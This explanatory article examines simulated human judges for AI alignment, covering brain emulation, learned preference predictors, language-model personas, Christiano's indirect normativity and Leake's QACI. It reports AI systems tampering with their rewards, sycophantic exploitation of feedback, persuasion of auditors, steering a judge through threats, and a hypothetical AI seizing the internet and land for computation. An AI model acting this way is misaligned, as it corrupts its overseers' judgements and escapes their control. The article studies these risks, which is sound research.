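# Brain emulations, predictive models of people and language-model personas as simulated judges

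## Why a simulated person might judge an AI's work, and how such a judge can fail

A simulated judge is a computer program that judges an AI system's work in place of a human. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. In several alignment proposals, a simulated person, often a researcher, makes the final judgment, and a powerful AI system searches for plans or answers that this person will judge favourably. Depending on the proposal, the simulated person is an emulation of a real brain, a model trained to predict what one particular person would say, or a language model (the kind of text-producing program behind ChatGPT) responding as a person would.

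The searching system is an *optimiser*: it looks through plans or outputs for those that score highest on some measure. The *judge*, or evaluator, produces that score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a common example. During training, a model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the developers update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever the signals rate highly.

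A machine can score some kinds of work, as when a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that much of AI safety research has no such check, because it often involves forecasting the risks of systems that nobody has built yet, so human judgement has to serve as the ground truth. Writing the goal down as a formula does not solve this problem. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) explains that human values are so specific that a complete list is hard to write, and that by Goodhart's law a measure tends to stop being a good one once a system optimises for it.

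### The trouble with asking a real person

Expert judgement is slow. Baig and colleagues needed human verdicts as a comparison to test whether AI models can pick the better of two safety research proposals. Four researchers rated each proposal, spending 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on every batch of 15. The 135 proposals took 90 hours of expert time, or 40 minutes each. At that rate, rating 10,000 proposals from an optimiser would take more than three working years. The professionals who graded work for *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on real occupational tasks, took over an hour on average for each comparison.

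People are also open to influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders try to change people's minds on British policy questions. The AI systems shifted opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. Of the people who started out against a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various human groups. Knowing the subject helped only a little, as the AI advantage was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. The participants were members of the public, and a researcher reading a technical plan is in a different position, but Hackenburg and colleagues list the people who audit AI systems among those whom a misaligned system might try to persuade. When the experimenters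 held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead over coached debaters disappeared, so limiting how much the optimiser can send a judge to read might be a crude defence.

Replacing the human with a program would ease most of this. Its operators could run a thousand copies in parallel and get through 10,000 proposals in the time one copy needs for ten. They could reset it and ask the same question in different words, whereas a person would remember the first time. They could give it a simulated month on a question for which the original person has only an afternoon. They could also isolate it from email, colleagues and any conversation with the optimiser. The isolation would be incomplete, because the judge would still have to read a plan that the optimiser wrote.

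Automated judges that imitate experts in general already exist, with mixed results. The experimental grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The gap is wider on safety proposals, where the best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

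### Three candidates for the part

Suppose an imaginary safety researcher, Nora Feld, is unavailable, so a simulation of her must judge which of two research plans is safer. Both plans use a detector that flags when a language model is lying. Plan A uses the detector only to monitor the model. Plan B also trains the model until the detector stops flagging it, which might make the model honest or might teach it to lie in ways the detector misses.

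A *brain emulation* is a program that reproduces how a particular brain works from a scan of its structure, closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but an emulation of Feld would take as input a scan of her brain, a model of how neurons behave, and the text of both plans, converted into the signals her eyes would send while she read. It would then compute, moment by moment, how activity spreads through the copied network. The output would be whatever Feld would have said or typed, such as "plan A", her reasons, or an objection to the question. Her views on AI safety would have to arise from the connections between the simulated neurons, because no part of the program stores them separately.

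A *learned predictor* skips the brain and models the verdicts. Developers train it on a particular person's recorded judgements or behaviour so that it predicts that person's next ones. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, built one for each of seven quantum-algorithm researchers, using 15 past choices between pairs of research proposals from each. A language model first scores every proposal on six criteria, among them novelty, importance and generality. For a new pair the system takes the six differences in score, x₁ to x₆, and computes

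U = w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆ + rule adjustments.

The weights w start from a general pattern of preference and are adjusted to fit the individual, while the rules handle cases that fixed weights get wrong. If U is positive, the system predicts that the person will choose the first proposal. For Feld, the system would take a short record of her past choices and the two new plans, and output the letter A or B without giving reasons.

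A *language-model persona* is a character, real or invented, that a language model speaks as because of its prompt or training. Here, someone writes a prompt telling the model that it is Nora Feld, adds her papers or an interview with her, and pastes in the two plans. The model generates a likely continuation of that text piece by piece, producing a paragraph in her style that ends with a verdict. A *digital twin* is a persona meant to answer as one real person would, which developers build from that person's answers or interview.

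Personas are by far the easiest of the three to make, but they can sound like the person and still make different choices. As a comparison, Fan and colleagues tested something close to a persona. A language model summarised each researcher's 15 choices as a written profile, then predicted new choices from the profile. This method scored 0.481, while the learned predictor scored 0.693. The score is the share of new choices predicted correctly whichever proposal comes first, with more weight on the choices the researcher felt sure about. When they switched the underlying model to Claude Opus 5, the profile method scored 0.634 and the predictor 0.664. With only 70 test choices, that gap is too small to settle which method is better.

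### Copying error and the person's own error

When a simulated judge gets something wrong, the fault may lie in the copy or in the original. *Copying error* is the difference between the simulation's verdict and the real person's. The *person's own error* is the difference between the real person's verdict and the correct one. The two add up:

simulation − correct = (simulation − person) + (person − correct).

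Suppose each plan has a correct safety score out of 100, the score it would get from someone who knew exactly how the plan would turn out.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Safer plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 70 | 60 | A, by 10 |
| Feld's score | 66 | 64 | A, by 2 |
| Simulation's score | 63 | 65 | B, by 2 |

The simulation's scores are all within three points of Feld's, but it still picks the wrong plan. Feld's own errors (−4 on plan A, +4 on plan B) caused most of the shift, cutting plan A's lead from 10 points to 2. The copying errors (−3 and +1) then put plan B ahead. A perfect copy of Feld would have chosen correctly, but by only 2 points. Copying errors can also offset Feld's own. A copy that gave plan A a 69 would be just as far from Feld's score as the one in the table, but much closer to the true score.

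Copying error is easier to measure than Feld's own error, because someone can ask Feld but nobody has the correct scores. Disagreement between experts does set a minimum for their error rate. If two researchers disagree about which of two proposals is better, and one really is better, then one of the researchers is wrong. Baig and colleagues found that researchers' first impressions agreed only 53% of the time. On that assumption, their average error rate was at least 23.5%, half of the remaining 47%, and flawless copies of them would do no better. After discussion, and counting only the most confident judgements, agreement rose to 68%. Some of the disagreement came from raters who had misread a proposal, a mistake that extra thinking time could remove. Extra time would not fix copying errors, which may build up over a long run.

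### Tampering and exploitation

Both kinds of error can arise without anyone trying to cause them. An optimiser adds pressure towards verdicts that are too favourable, because it gains from them, and it can obtain them in two ways.

*Tampering* means changing the judge itself: its code, weights, training data or output channel. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) illustrate it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* with a grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object earns or loses a point, and the agent can flip a setting by walking onto its square. An agent that maximises points sets both to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds. The equivalent in Feld's case would be to edit the file that holds her emulation, or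 to slip forged choices into the record that trains her predictor. Language models have done something similar in the laboratory. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, though nobody had trained them to do that. They did so less than 1% of the time and under artificial conditions, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it.

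*Exploitation* means finding inputs that the judge rates too highly, without changing the judge. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using an extra reward signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The users and buttons stayed the same, but the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and the company began withdrawing it within three days. OpenAI said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Simulated judges also have weaknesses, including some that no human would share. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order in which a model saw two proposals, its stated probabilities moved by up to 25 percentage points. An optimiser that controlled the order could get a better rating for its proposal without improving it.

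The distinction between the two is not always sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a related distinction between agents that exploit a flawed score and agents that exploit bugs in their environment, but notes that the categories overlap. Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering when an agent corrupts the information a reward function receives, for example by faking a sensor reading. Under the definition above, this is exploitation, because the judge itself is unchanged. The distinction is even less clear with live humans, because months of clever argument can lastingly change a person's opinions, whereas a simulation that its operators reset after every verdict does not remember the argument.

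Tampering and exploitation need different defences. Passwords, backups and restricted access help against tampering, but they don't prevent exploitation, because the optimiser can exploit a flaw in the judge just by submitting a plan. Some argue that enough search will find such a flaw in any judge.

### Four properties to compare

*Fidelity* is how closely the simulated judge's verdicts match those the real person would give. The evidence for it comes from comparing their answers to the same fresh questions. Ideally the person answers twice, because people don't always agree with their own earlier answers. A small set of questions makes the measurement imprecise. Fan and colleagues held back ten pairs per researcher, so one pair can change a researcher's result by about ten percentage points.

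*Grounding* is how firmly the judge is tied to one identifiable real person against whom it can be checked. A judge can score well on fidelity but poorly on grounding, because people in the same profession agree about a lot. In the same experiment, the general pattern of preference scored 0.680 before any adjustment to the individual, and fitting each researcher's own choices raised that to 0.693. So nearly all of the predictor's success came from modelling what researchers in general prefer. Questions on which two people disagree give better evidence of grounding. Two of the seven researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, and the full system recovered more of those conflicts than a version that only adjusted the weights.

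The third property is *resistance to an optimiser*. Accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of it, because an optimiser searches for unusual ones. A proper test would let an optimiser search for plans that the simulated judge rates highly, then have the real person rate them. If the simulated Feld gives these plans 95 and the real Feld gives them 60, the search has found errors in the simulation. A plan that fools both would pass this test, so a second check is needed against how the plans turn out.

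*Available evidence* refers to what the field has done so far: whether anyone has built such a judge, tested it on named people, and asked it the kind of question it would face in use. A predictor of taste in quantum algorithms provides some evidence about how well a predictor of Feld's views on deception would work. A proof about an idealised agent is a different kind of evidence, and is only as good as its assumptions.

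### A judge that somebody runs and a judge that somebody only defines

The judges measured so far were all programs or people that actually gave answers, but a judge can also exist purely as a definition. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number is exactly defined, and although nobody could ever count up to it, mathematicians can estimate it very well because a theorem gives the approximate density of the primes. Similarly, someone could tell an optimiser to satisfy the verdict Feld would reach after a thousand years of thought, and leave it to estimate that verdict. Christiano (2012) defined a goal along these lines in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. A commenter in the online discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation* noted that an AI does not have to run a program to follow its output, and only has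 to reason about what the program would probably output.

A definition can specify a thousand years of deliberation without anyone having to compute it, and it has no file to edit. Everitt and colleagues analyse one design of this type, in which the agent pursues the reward function that its user would have settled on if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Nothing the agent does now can change what the user would have settled on. Under their assumptions, the agent's only remaining incentive is to find out more about it, though they warn that this could extend to forcefully interrogating the user. Defining emulations without running them also mostly removes an ethical worry. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) name the mistreatment of AI systems that merit moral consideration as a danger alongside misalignment, and sealing a thousand emulations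 of Feld in a room for a simulated month might be a case of it.

The optimiser might be unable to work out the verdict by reasoning alone. Commenters in *Formalizing value extrapolation* feared that it would then seize vast computing resources to run the program after all. They also asked whether it could indirectly steer the hypothetical person's answer if that person considered how the optimiser was likely to behave. Nobody can compare an uncomputed verdict with the real Feld's, so the copying error goes unmeasured. The optimiser's guess at the verdict adds further error.

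## Two proposals that define the judge as one particular person

Two alignment researchers have described in detail how an AI's goal could be defined by the hypothetical verdict of one real person. Christiano's 2012 proposal uses what the person would write after centuries of thought in an imaginary setting with as much computing power as they could use. Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), from 2022 and 2023, uses what the person would have written on one day in the past if a file on their computer had been different. Both are examples of *indirect normativity*. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as an attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them directly.

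### Christiano's definition

The designers first turn a real person into a mathematical object. One way is to use a brain emulation, a physical model of the brain, which requires a scan that nobody has yet made.

The other way is to define the person by their behaviour. The designers put the person in a closed room, record everything that goes in and comes out, and define the person as the simplest program that reproduces the record. They never need to find this program, because the definition specifies it even if nobody knows what it looks like. But the simplest program that matches the record might not be a person. Christiano later said that the closed room was never really necessary.

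Some readers worried that minds are too fragile for this, since a small mistake in simulating a brain could turn its output into nonsense. Christiano replied that fragility helps, because if a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions, a few observations of the real person are enough to rule it out. This works only for mistakes that show up quickly. A model of Nora Feld (the imaginary safety researcher) that matches her for a week but drifts away after 200 simulated years would pass every check against the recording.

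Next, the designers specify Feld's setting, a simulated room with a computer of unlimited speed and memory, where she would have centuries to think. She could run experiments that no real machine could finish, or design minds better than her own and consult them.

Finally, her output defines what the AI should maximise. In Christiano's version she writes the definition of a single number, U, and the AI acts to make U as large as possible. She doesn't have to write a list of values, or even a function that rates possible worlds. Her definition of U can refer to anything, including the AI itself. Feld might define U so that it is high only if the AI rebuilds itself into a safer system that she designed during her centuries of thought.

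The AI would estimate the outcome instead of simulating it. Christiano hoped that, since people can already guess some of what Feld would conclude (she is unlikely to want everyone dead), an AI as clever as a person could do the same, and could learn more by watching people or asking them. It would only need to understand roughly what the definition is about. He added that this assumes the process works for the reasons its designers think it does.

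Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, the scheme was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without any restrictions. This is a low standard, but a goal such as "maximise the number of smiling faces" does not meet it. He did not consider the scheme an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the designers have to make choices about the setting, such as whether to include hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, so the designers might leave hunger out. But knowing what it is to suffer may be part of what makes people care about others, so leaving it out might change Feld's ethics. The designers also have to decide how long the simulation lasts. Each decision could affect what she concludes after several centuries, and the mathematics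 doesn't determine which is right. The essay argues that the scheme replaces the question of right and wrong, which people have discussed for thousands of years, with questions that nobody has intuitions about.

Another critic complained that the scheme leaves all the hard work to people who don't exist. In the critic's view, it assumes one powerful procedure to model a researcher and another to get the model to solve the problem, when researchers could be studying human decision-making directly. A defender answered that nobody had a workable way to do that, and that the scheme at least gave mathematicians something to work on.

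### Finding a person through a random file

Leake co-founded Orthogonal, a European non-profit that made QACI its main project when it launched in 2023. QACI replaces Christiano's imaginary room with an ordinary day in a real person's life.

Suppose the person is Feld. One morning a program on her laptop turns noise from the webcam into one gigabyte of random data. Leake calls this file the *question*. Feld opens it, sees gibberish, and by the end of a fixed interval, perhaps a day, saves a second file, the *answer*. She understands the whole plan, which is necessary for it to work. Afterwards the operators start the AI.

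The AI's goal refers to the answer Feld would have saved if the noise on the laptop had been replaced with the sentence "what should the utility function be?", followed by enough spaces to fill the gigabyte. (A utility function assigns a score to each possible outcome.) This is the counterfactual in the scheme's name, and the answer she actually saved matters little. If Feld opened the file and found a readable sentence, she would know at once that she was in the hypothetical version of the day and that her answer counted.

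The random file serves as a serial number. One gigabyte is eight billion bits, so two such files would practically never match by chance. An AI that looks for that exact string in its model of the world should find Feld's laptop on that morning. The file contains nothing about her opinions, but once the AI has found her, it can learn about her by other means, such as reading her papers, asking her questions or scanning her brain.

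The reason for pointing at data is that an AI's concepts may change as it learns. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* argues that a goal written in human concepts could change meaning as this happens, while a goal made entirely of mathematics would not. In the discussion of that post, a member of the project compared QACI with getting an AI to maximise diamonds. Specifying a diamond requires saying what counts as one under whatever physics the AI eventually discovers, whereas a unique string of bits should be easier to recognise.

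A day is far too short to decide what a very powerful AI should maximise, so Leake lets the answer be a mathematical expression that contains a further question. On her first hypothetical day, Feld might make some notes and save this:

QACI("Day 2. Here is what I worked out so far: …")

The value of this expression is whatever Feld would have answered if the laptop had held that text in the morning. This second Feld starts from the same morning, so she has the same memories as the first and knows about the earlier work only from the file. She adds to the notes and passes them on. A gigabyte holds about a billion characters, which is plenty of room. When a later Feld saves a finished function, it becomes the value of the expression the previous Feld wrote, and so on back to the first.

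Leake compares this to sending messages to one's past self at a fixed point in time. Nobody sets the number of days beforehand. Any Feld can call one or more successors, or hand over to a different kind of deliberation. Each restart also returns the outside world to the same day. Leake expects that in reality somebody would build a dangerous AI before researchers finished their work, but the hypothetical Felds can work for a total of a thousand years without the world advancing past that day.

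The choice of person therefore matters a great deal. Leake considers this progress, because it turns a large part of the alignment problem into finding someone "smart and reasonable" who is likely to keep their values intact. Leake argues that if that person cares about everyone, satisfying their values means satisfying other people's too.

### The formula

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson wrote the scheme out as mathematics. In their version, the final answer scores each action the AI could take from 0 to 1, instead of scoring whole worlds. A fairly weak AI might then find a modest action that scores highly, such as writing a piece of advice. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano was unsure about scoring actions rather than worlds, because maximising the value of the world might be a useful principle to build a system around.

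With slightly simplified notation, the central formula is

QACI(α, γ, ξ, q′)(π) = Σᵨ Loc(α, F(γ(q′)), Sign(π, q′), ξ)(ρ).

It gives a weight to each possible answer π. The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | a hypothesis about the universe: how it started and how it develops |
| q | the original random file |
| q′ | the text that replaces q, of the same length |
| γ | a location for q: a function that takes any replacement text and returns the world with that text where q was |
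| F(γ(q′)) | the possible futures of that altered world, with a weight for each |
| π | a candidate answer |
| Sign(π, q′) | the candidate answer with a long code in front, computed from π and q′ together |
| ξ | information that several searches can share, such as how to read a laptop's memory from a description of its atoms |
| ρ | a location for the signed answer in one of the futures |
| Loc | a measure of how well a location fits |
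| Σᵨ | the sum over all locations ρ |

Evaluating the formula means taking a hypothesis about the universe, finding the random file in it, replacing that file with the new question, running the altered world forward, and looking for a signed answer. An answer gets a high weight if it is easy to find in those futures with simple methods.

The code in front of the answer is meant to exclude programs that contain an answer of their own and output that instead of reading one off Feld's disk. Leake and Persson require a code that would take too much computation for such programs, or for the AI, to produce, but that Feld's own computers could produce. They provisionally set its length at 2³¹ bits, about 268 megabytes, which leaves roughly 730 megabytes of a one-gigabyte file for the answer.

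Most of the difficulty is inside Loc. It considers pairs of programs, f and g. Program f takes a complete description of a world and splits it into the file b and everything else, τ. Program g does the reverse, putting a replacement b′ together with τ to make an altered world. Each pair contributes

K(f, g | ξ) × δ(ω) × S(ω, ω′) ÷ (R(f) + R(g)),

averaged over all possible replacements b′. Here K is larger for simpler programs, given the shared information ξ. The world in which f finds the file is ω, and δ(ω) is that world's weight among the pasts or futures under search. The altered world is ω′, and S measures how much history the two worlds have in common. R is the running time of each program. So the formula favours simple, fast programs that change the file and leave the past as it was. There is no penalty for the size of τ, which has to contain the rest of the universe.

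The AI cannot be sure which hypothesis is right, so it averages over them:

Score(a) = Σₕ w(h) Σᵤ pₕ(u) u(a).

In this formula, a is an action, h is a complete hypothesis about the universe and the question's location within it, and w(h) is the weight of that hypothesis. The term u is a scoring function that Feld might have returned, and pₕ(u) is its probability if h is true. Two further data files, which might include the AI's own code, an explanation of the plan and a copy of Wikipedia, help the AI to locate itself. The operators create one before the random file and the other after it but before the launch. The formula only counts hypotheses in which the question comes before the second of these two files.

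To illustrate the averaging, suppose Feld's function gives 0.8 to writing advice and 0.3 to building a million factories. A false location, where the AI mistakes some other process for Feld, gives them 0 and 1. If the true location has 90% of the weight, advice scores 0.72 and the factories score 0.37. If it has 60%, advice scores 0.48 and the factories score 0.58, so the AI builds the factories even though it thinks the true location is more likely. The factories score higher whenever the false location has more than a third of the weight. Leake defends averaging because an AI that settled on its single best guess would ignore the chance of being wrong. That is sensible when the alternatives are honest mistakes, but it gives an impostor with extreme preferences more influence than its probability suggests.

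Nobody can compute these formulas exactly. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version, calls the scheme "highly uncomputable" and relies on a powerful AI to make useful guesses about the result. Work on QACI also seems to have stopped. Leake considered a revision, QACI2, that would have dropped the random file and identified the person as whoever was interacting with the AI's computer, but now regards it as superseded by a later design called ESP. Leake still lists QACI and ESP as the project's notable attempts at a formal goal, but QACI remains a specification with no working system.

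### What a fixed fact protects

If Christiano's definition picks out a program and a setting, then no AI can change U, just as no AI can change how many prime numbers there are below one million. QACI adds protection by having the operators launch the AI after the interval is over, so it cannot have bribed Feld that morning or altered the file she opened.

This rules out tampering with the judge, as long as the definition picks out the right judge. The formula itself may be unchangeable, but the AI's memory holds a copy that can be edited. An AI that already pursued the formula would have little reason to edit that copy, because the edited goal would lead to worse results by the original one. Several readers of Leake's proposal thought the hard part was building such an AI in the first place, since nobody knows how to give a powerful AI an arbitrary mathematical goal. Leake accepted that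 QACI needs such an AI, and treated the choice of goal as a separate problem that someone also has to solve.

The protection also depends on finding the right event. *A rough sketch* warns that hostile intelligences anywhere in the world, including in the future, could set up question-answering processes that match the definition. The AI can't change the past, but if the formula also searches the future, a future impostor might capture most of the weight. The later formalisation tries to prevent this by preferring the match closest in time and by requiring the question to come before the AI. It doesn't rule out impostors in other possible universes. One reader imagined aliens who fake the whole scene, including the laptop, for every possible random file. Leake was not confident that the scheme would withstand this and suggested that more cryptography might help.

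Even if the right person is the judge, the AI acts on its estimate of her answer, and early estimates could be poor. In Leake's account of how things might go, the AI takes over the internet and turns large uninhabited areas into computers to improve its estimates. It does this carefully, because even a rough guess about a human's goals implies that she would dislike destruction. A sceptical reader replied that researchers who could get an AI to do this safely would probably have solved alignment already. The sceptic has the stronger case, because the AI would take its most drastic actions while it knew least about Feld's wishes.

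Someone else suggested that the random file could make the AI cautious. The AI can't work out the file's contents by reasoning, so it doesn't know its goal until it finds the file, and it might avoid doing anything irreversible before then. But it might stay cautious forever, since it could never be completely certain that it had found the right laptop.

The definition also doesn't protect against exploitation. If Feld returns a scoring function with a mistake in it, the mistake becomes part of the mathematical fact, and the AI will look for actions that exploit it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* suggests that long thought might produce a function that is close to the best one but still wrong. Strongly optimising each function could lead to very different worlds.

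### Influence through the judge's own reasoning

Soon after Christiano published the definition, a commenter raised the worry that an optimiser could steer Feld's answer through her own reasoning about it.

Suppose Feld is choosing between a strict definition of U and a lenient one. The optimiser could reach 60% of the maximum under the strict definition and 100% under the lenient one. If she expects the optimiser to pursue either goal faithfully, she chooses the strict definition. If she expects it to react to a strict definition by causing a disaster, she chooses the lenient one.

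| How the optimiser would behave | What Feld chooses | What the optimiser achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues any definition faithfully | Strict | 60% |
| Causes a disaster if the definition is strict | Lenient | 100% |

Feld's choice is a fixed mathematical fact in both rows, but one that depends on how the optimiser makes decisions. An optimiser that compares the two rows will find it does better as the threatening kind. The commenter called this *acausal control*, meaning influence through a prediction instead of through cause and effect. But an optimiser that considers only the physical consequences of its actions would treat Feld's choice as already made and simply maximise it. The commenter later described the problem as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of object the person has to produce.

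A reply on the same thread was that the optimiser has no control over people who don't listen to it. This reverses the usual "AI box" problem of keeping a dangerous AI inside a sealed computer, because here the people are in the box and have to keep the AI out. Feld should receive no input from outside and write her answer without simulating the optimiser. She already has to avoid running dangerous AI programs on her unlimited computer, and the optimiser would be one more.

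Christiano's response weakened that defence. He expected the person to let the optimiser in eventually, once powerful enough, in order to control it. A researcher who is choosing a goal for a machine will want to work out what the machine would do with it. Another participant took him to mean that the ban on thinking about the optimiser was only a safety rule, which the people inside might drop once they understood enough theory.

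So the reply works while Feld knows little, and she has to judge when she knows enough to stop relying on it. QACI makes it harder for her to avoid information about the AI, because the function she returns receives the AI's data files as inputs, and Leake and Persson expect those files to include the AI's code.

Another possible threat comes from "basilisks", scenarios in which an imagined agent extorts people who reason about it. *an argument against indirect normativity* reports an objection involving them that Christiano agreed was serious, but the post leaves out the details because the forum had banned the subject. One person in the discussion pointed out that blackmail by a distant agent is a danger to any AI that lacks a reliable way of refusing it, however the AI got its goal. Another suggested that the simulated researchers could decline to bargain with anyone until they understood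 bargaining, but was more worried that the AI outside the simulation would lose a bargain and abandon the goal altogether. Leake and Persson considered a related risk when they chose how to combine scoring functions from different hypotheses. One alternative they mention to plain averaging is a bargaining rule called Rose, which might make it harder for one function to gain by threatening another.

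### A day that never happened

QACI also requires a correct account of what would have happened if the file had been different. The randomness helps because, if the noise is perfectly uniform, every possible file is equally likely, including one that consists of an English sentence and nearly a billion spaces. The laptop could therefore have held that file without violating the laws of physics.

It is less clear what else should change along with it. If the laptop had already backed up the noise, replacing only one copy would make the two copies inconsistent. Leake's informal description replaces every instance of the file. In the formula, everything outside the file stays the same, and S rewards altered worlds that share their history with the real one. But whoever designs a measure of shared history has to decide which similarities matter, and later questions in the chain describe increasingly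 strange situations. By day 500,000, for example, Feld opens a file presented as a summary of more than 1,300 years of her own work.

A critic asked whether such counterfactuals are defined well enough to be used in specifying a goal. Leake answered that they might be defined wrongly but could not be undefined, since the formula always picks out something. The critic replied that the concern was that the mathematics would be wrong, and suggested that the AI should remain uncertain about how to evaluate counterfactuals and use the method people would endorse. Leake thought an accurate method would be enough, without considering people's wishes.

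Leake is right that the formula has an answer, but that answer is of little use if it answers the wrong question. Nobody can observe the altered morning and compare it with what the formula implies. The closest available test would be to have the AI predict the real Feld's reply to a readable question on an ordinary morning, then ask her the question and compare. This would measure the copying error over one day, which is little evidence about the error by day 500,000.

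### Hostile processes inside the simulation

The world around the hypothetical Feld contains everything the real world did that morning, including other people's AI projects. Small changes grow over a day, so different runs of the interval will turn out differently. In one of them, somebody else's AI might become dangerous, realise that it is in a hypothetical world, and write its own goal into Feld's answer file. The real AI would then adopt that goal.

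The restart limits this risk, because a rival AI has only until the end of the interval to emerge. An interval from a time when AI systems were weaker would be safer still. Leake could only hope that no rival AI would emerge during the interval.

The unlimited computer in Christiano's sealed room creates a risk even though the room has no rival laboratories. If Feld used it to search a huge number of programs for one that solved her problem, she might find one that pursued its own goal and was good at persuading her. The same could happen in QACI, because her answer can contain any computation. A bad idea could also spread from one day's notes to the next without any hostile program. Leake had no solution for that but thought it unlikely enough that the plan was still promising.

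### A million steps in a row

Ordinary accidents matter too when the chain is long. Feld might go for a walk and get run over, or knock a cup of coffee onto the keyboard. If each step independently has a probability p of failing, the probability that n steps all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a chain of one million steps has about a 37% chance of succeeding, since (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻¹. If each step is a day, that chain is about 2,700 years of work. A chain of ten million steps would succeed less than once in 20,000 attempts. For a 99% chance of completing a million steps, the failure rate per step would have to be about one in a hundred million.

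The accidents that ruin the chain are those in which Feld signs and saves something that looks fine but is wrong. If Feld never saves an answer, an earlier Feld could have arranged for a second attempt. The formalisation also ignores text that does not parse as mathematics, and spilled coffee is very unlikely to produce a valid signature.

Leake's answer to accidents is to use many copies. Each step would put a thousand slightly different versions of the question to a thousand Felds, and a filter would discard missing or garbled answers and combine the rest. If copies fail independently, each with probability p of one in a million, then even with three copies and a majority vote, a step fails with a probability of only about 3p², or three in a trillion. A million such steps would all succeed 99.9997% of the time. Leake acknowledged that the start of the chain would still rely on a small number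 of Felds, but a few steps with a one-in-a-million chance of failure add very little risk.

The calculation changes if a single fault can affect every copy. Let c be the probability of such a fault at each step. The chance of getting through n steps is then at most about e⁻ᶜⁿ, however many copies there are. If c is one in a million, the chance of getting through a million steps is at most about 37%, the same as with one Feld. A hostile AI that gained control of the simulated world could corrupt all thousand answers, and Leake conceded that having the copies check one another would probably not stop it. An error in the filter would also affect every answer.

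All of Feld's copies also share her mistakes, even without an unlucky day. If a thousand perfect copies read the two plans from the earlier example in slightly different words, averaging their scores would cancel out slips of attention, but the average would still put plan A about four points too low and plan B about four points too high.

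## How close brain emulation is to producing a judge

Christiano's goal can refer to an emulation of Nora Feld that nobody ever runs. To get answers from an emulated judge, someone has to build and run the emulation, and nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. Both match the original's outputs, but a simulation can do so by any means that works, while an emulation must reproduce, at some chosen level of detail, the internal processes that caused them. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

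The main attraction of an emulated judge is that it could draw on memories the person never wrote down. Feld may never have written about anything like plan B, which trains a model until a lie detector stops flagging it. Her opinion of the plan might depend on a failed experiment she never published. An emulation would still contain her memory of the experiment, if the scan captured it.

### The wiring and the rules

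The first half of brain emulation is a scan showing which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another). A complete map of these connections is called a *connectome*. To make one, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can run through 50,000 images, so even a very low error rate per image can leave the traced fibre cut in two or joined to the wrong cell.

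Electron microscopes show shapes but little chemistry. Two synapses can look alike but have different receptors, and the receptors affect how strongly a signal gets through. A newer method, *expansion microscopy*, embeds the tissue in a gel and swells it until the synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. It also lets researchers label particular proteins.

The second half is knowing the rules by which neurons compute and change. One of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, describes a cell by its voltage V:

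τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I.

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the incoming current, R is the cell's electrical resistance and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and V resets. The spike raises or lowers the voltage of connected neurons by an amount that depends on the strength of each synapse. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and track the channels that let ions through its membrane.

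The strengths of synapses also change, which neuroscientists call *plasticity*. A busy synapse can strengthen or weaken within a second. Longer-lasting changes take minutes or hours and help store memories. Over days or weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. A scan captures the wiring at one moment, so the rules have to produce every later change.

### A worm that follows a scent

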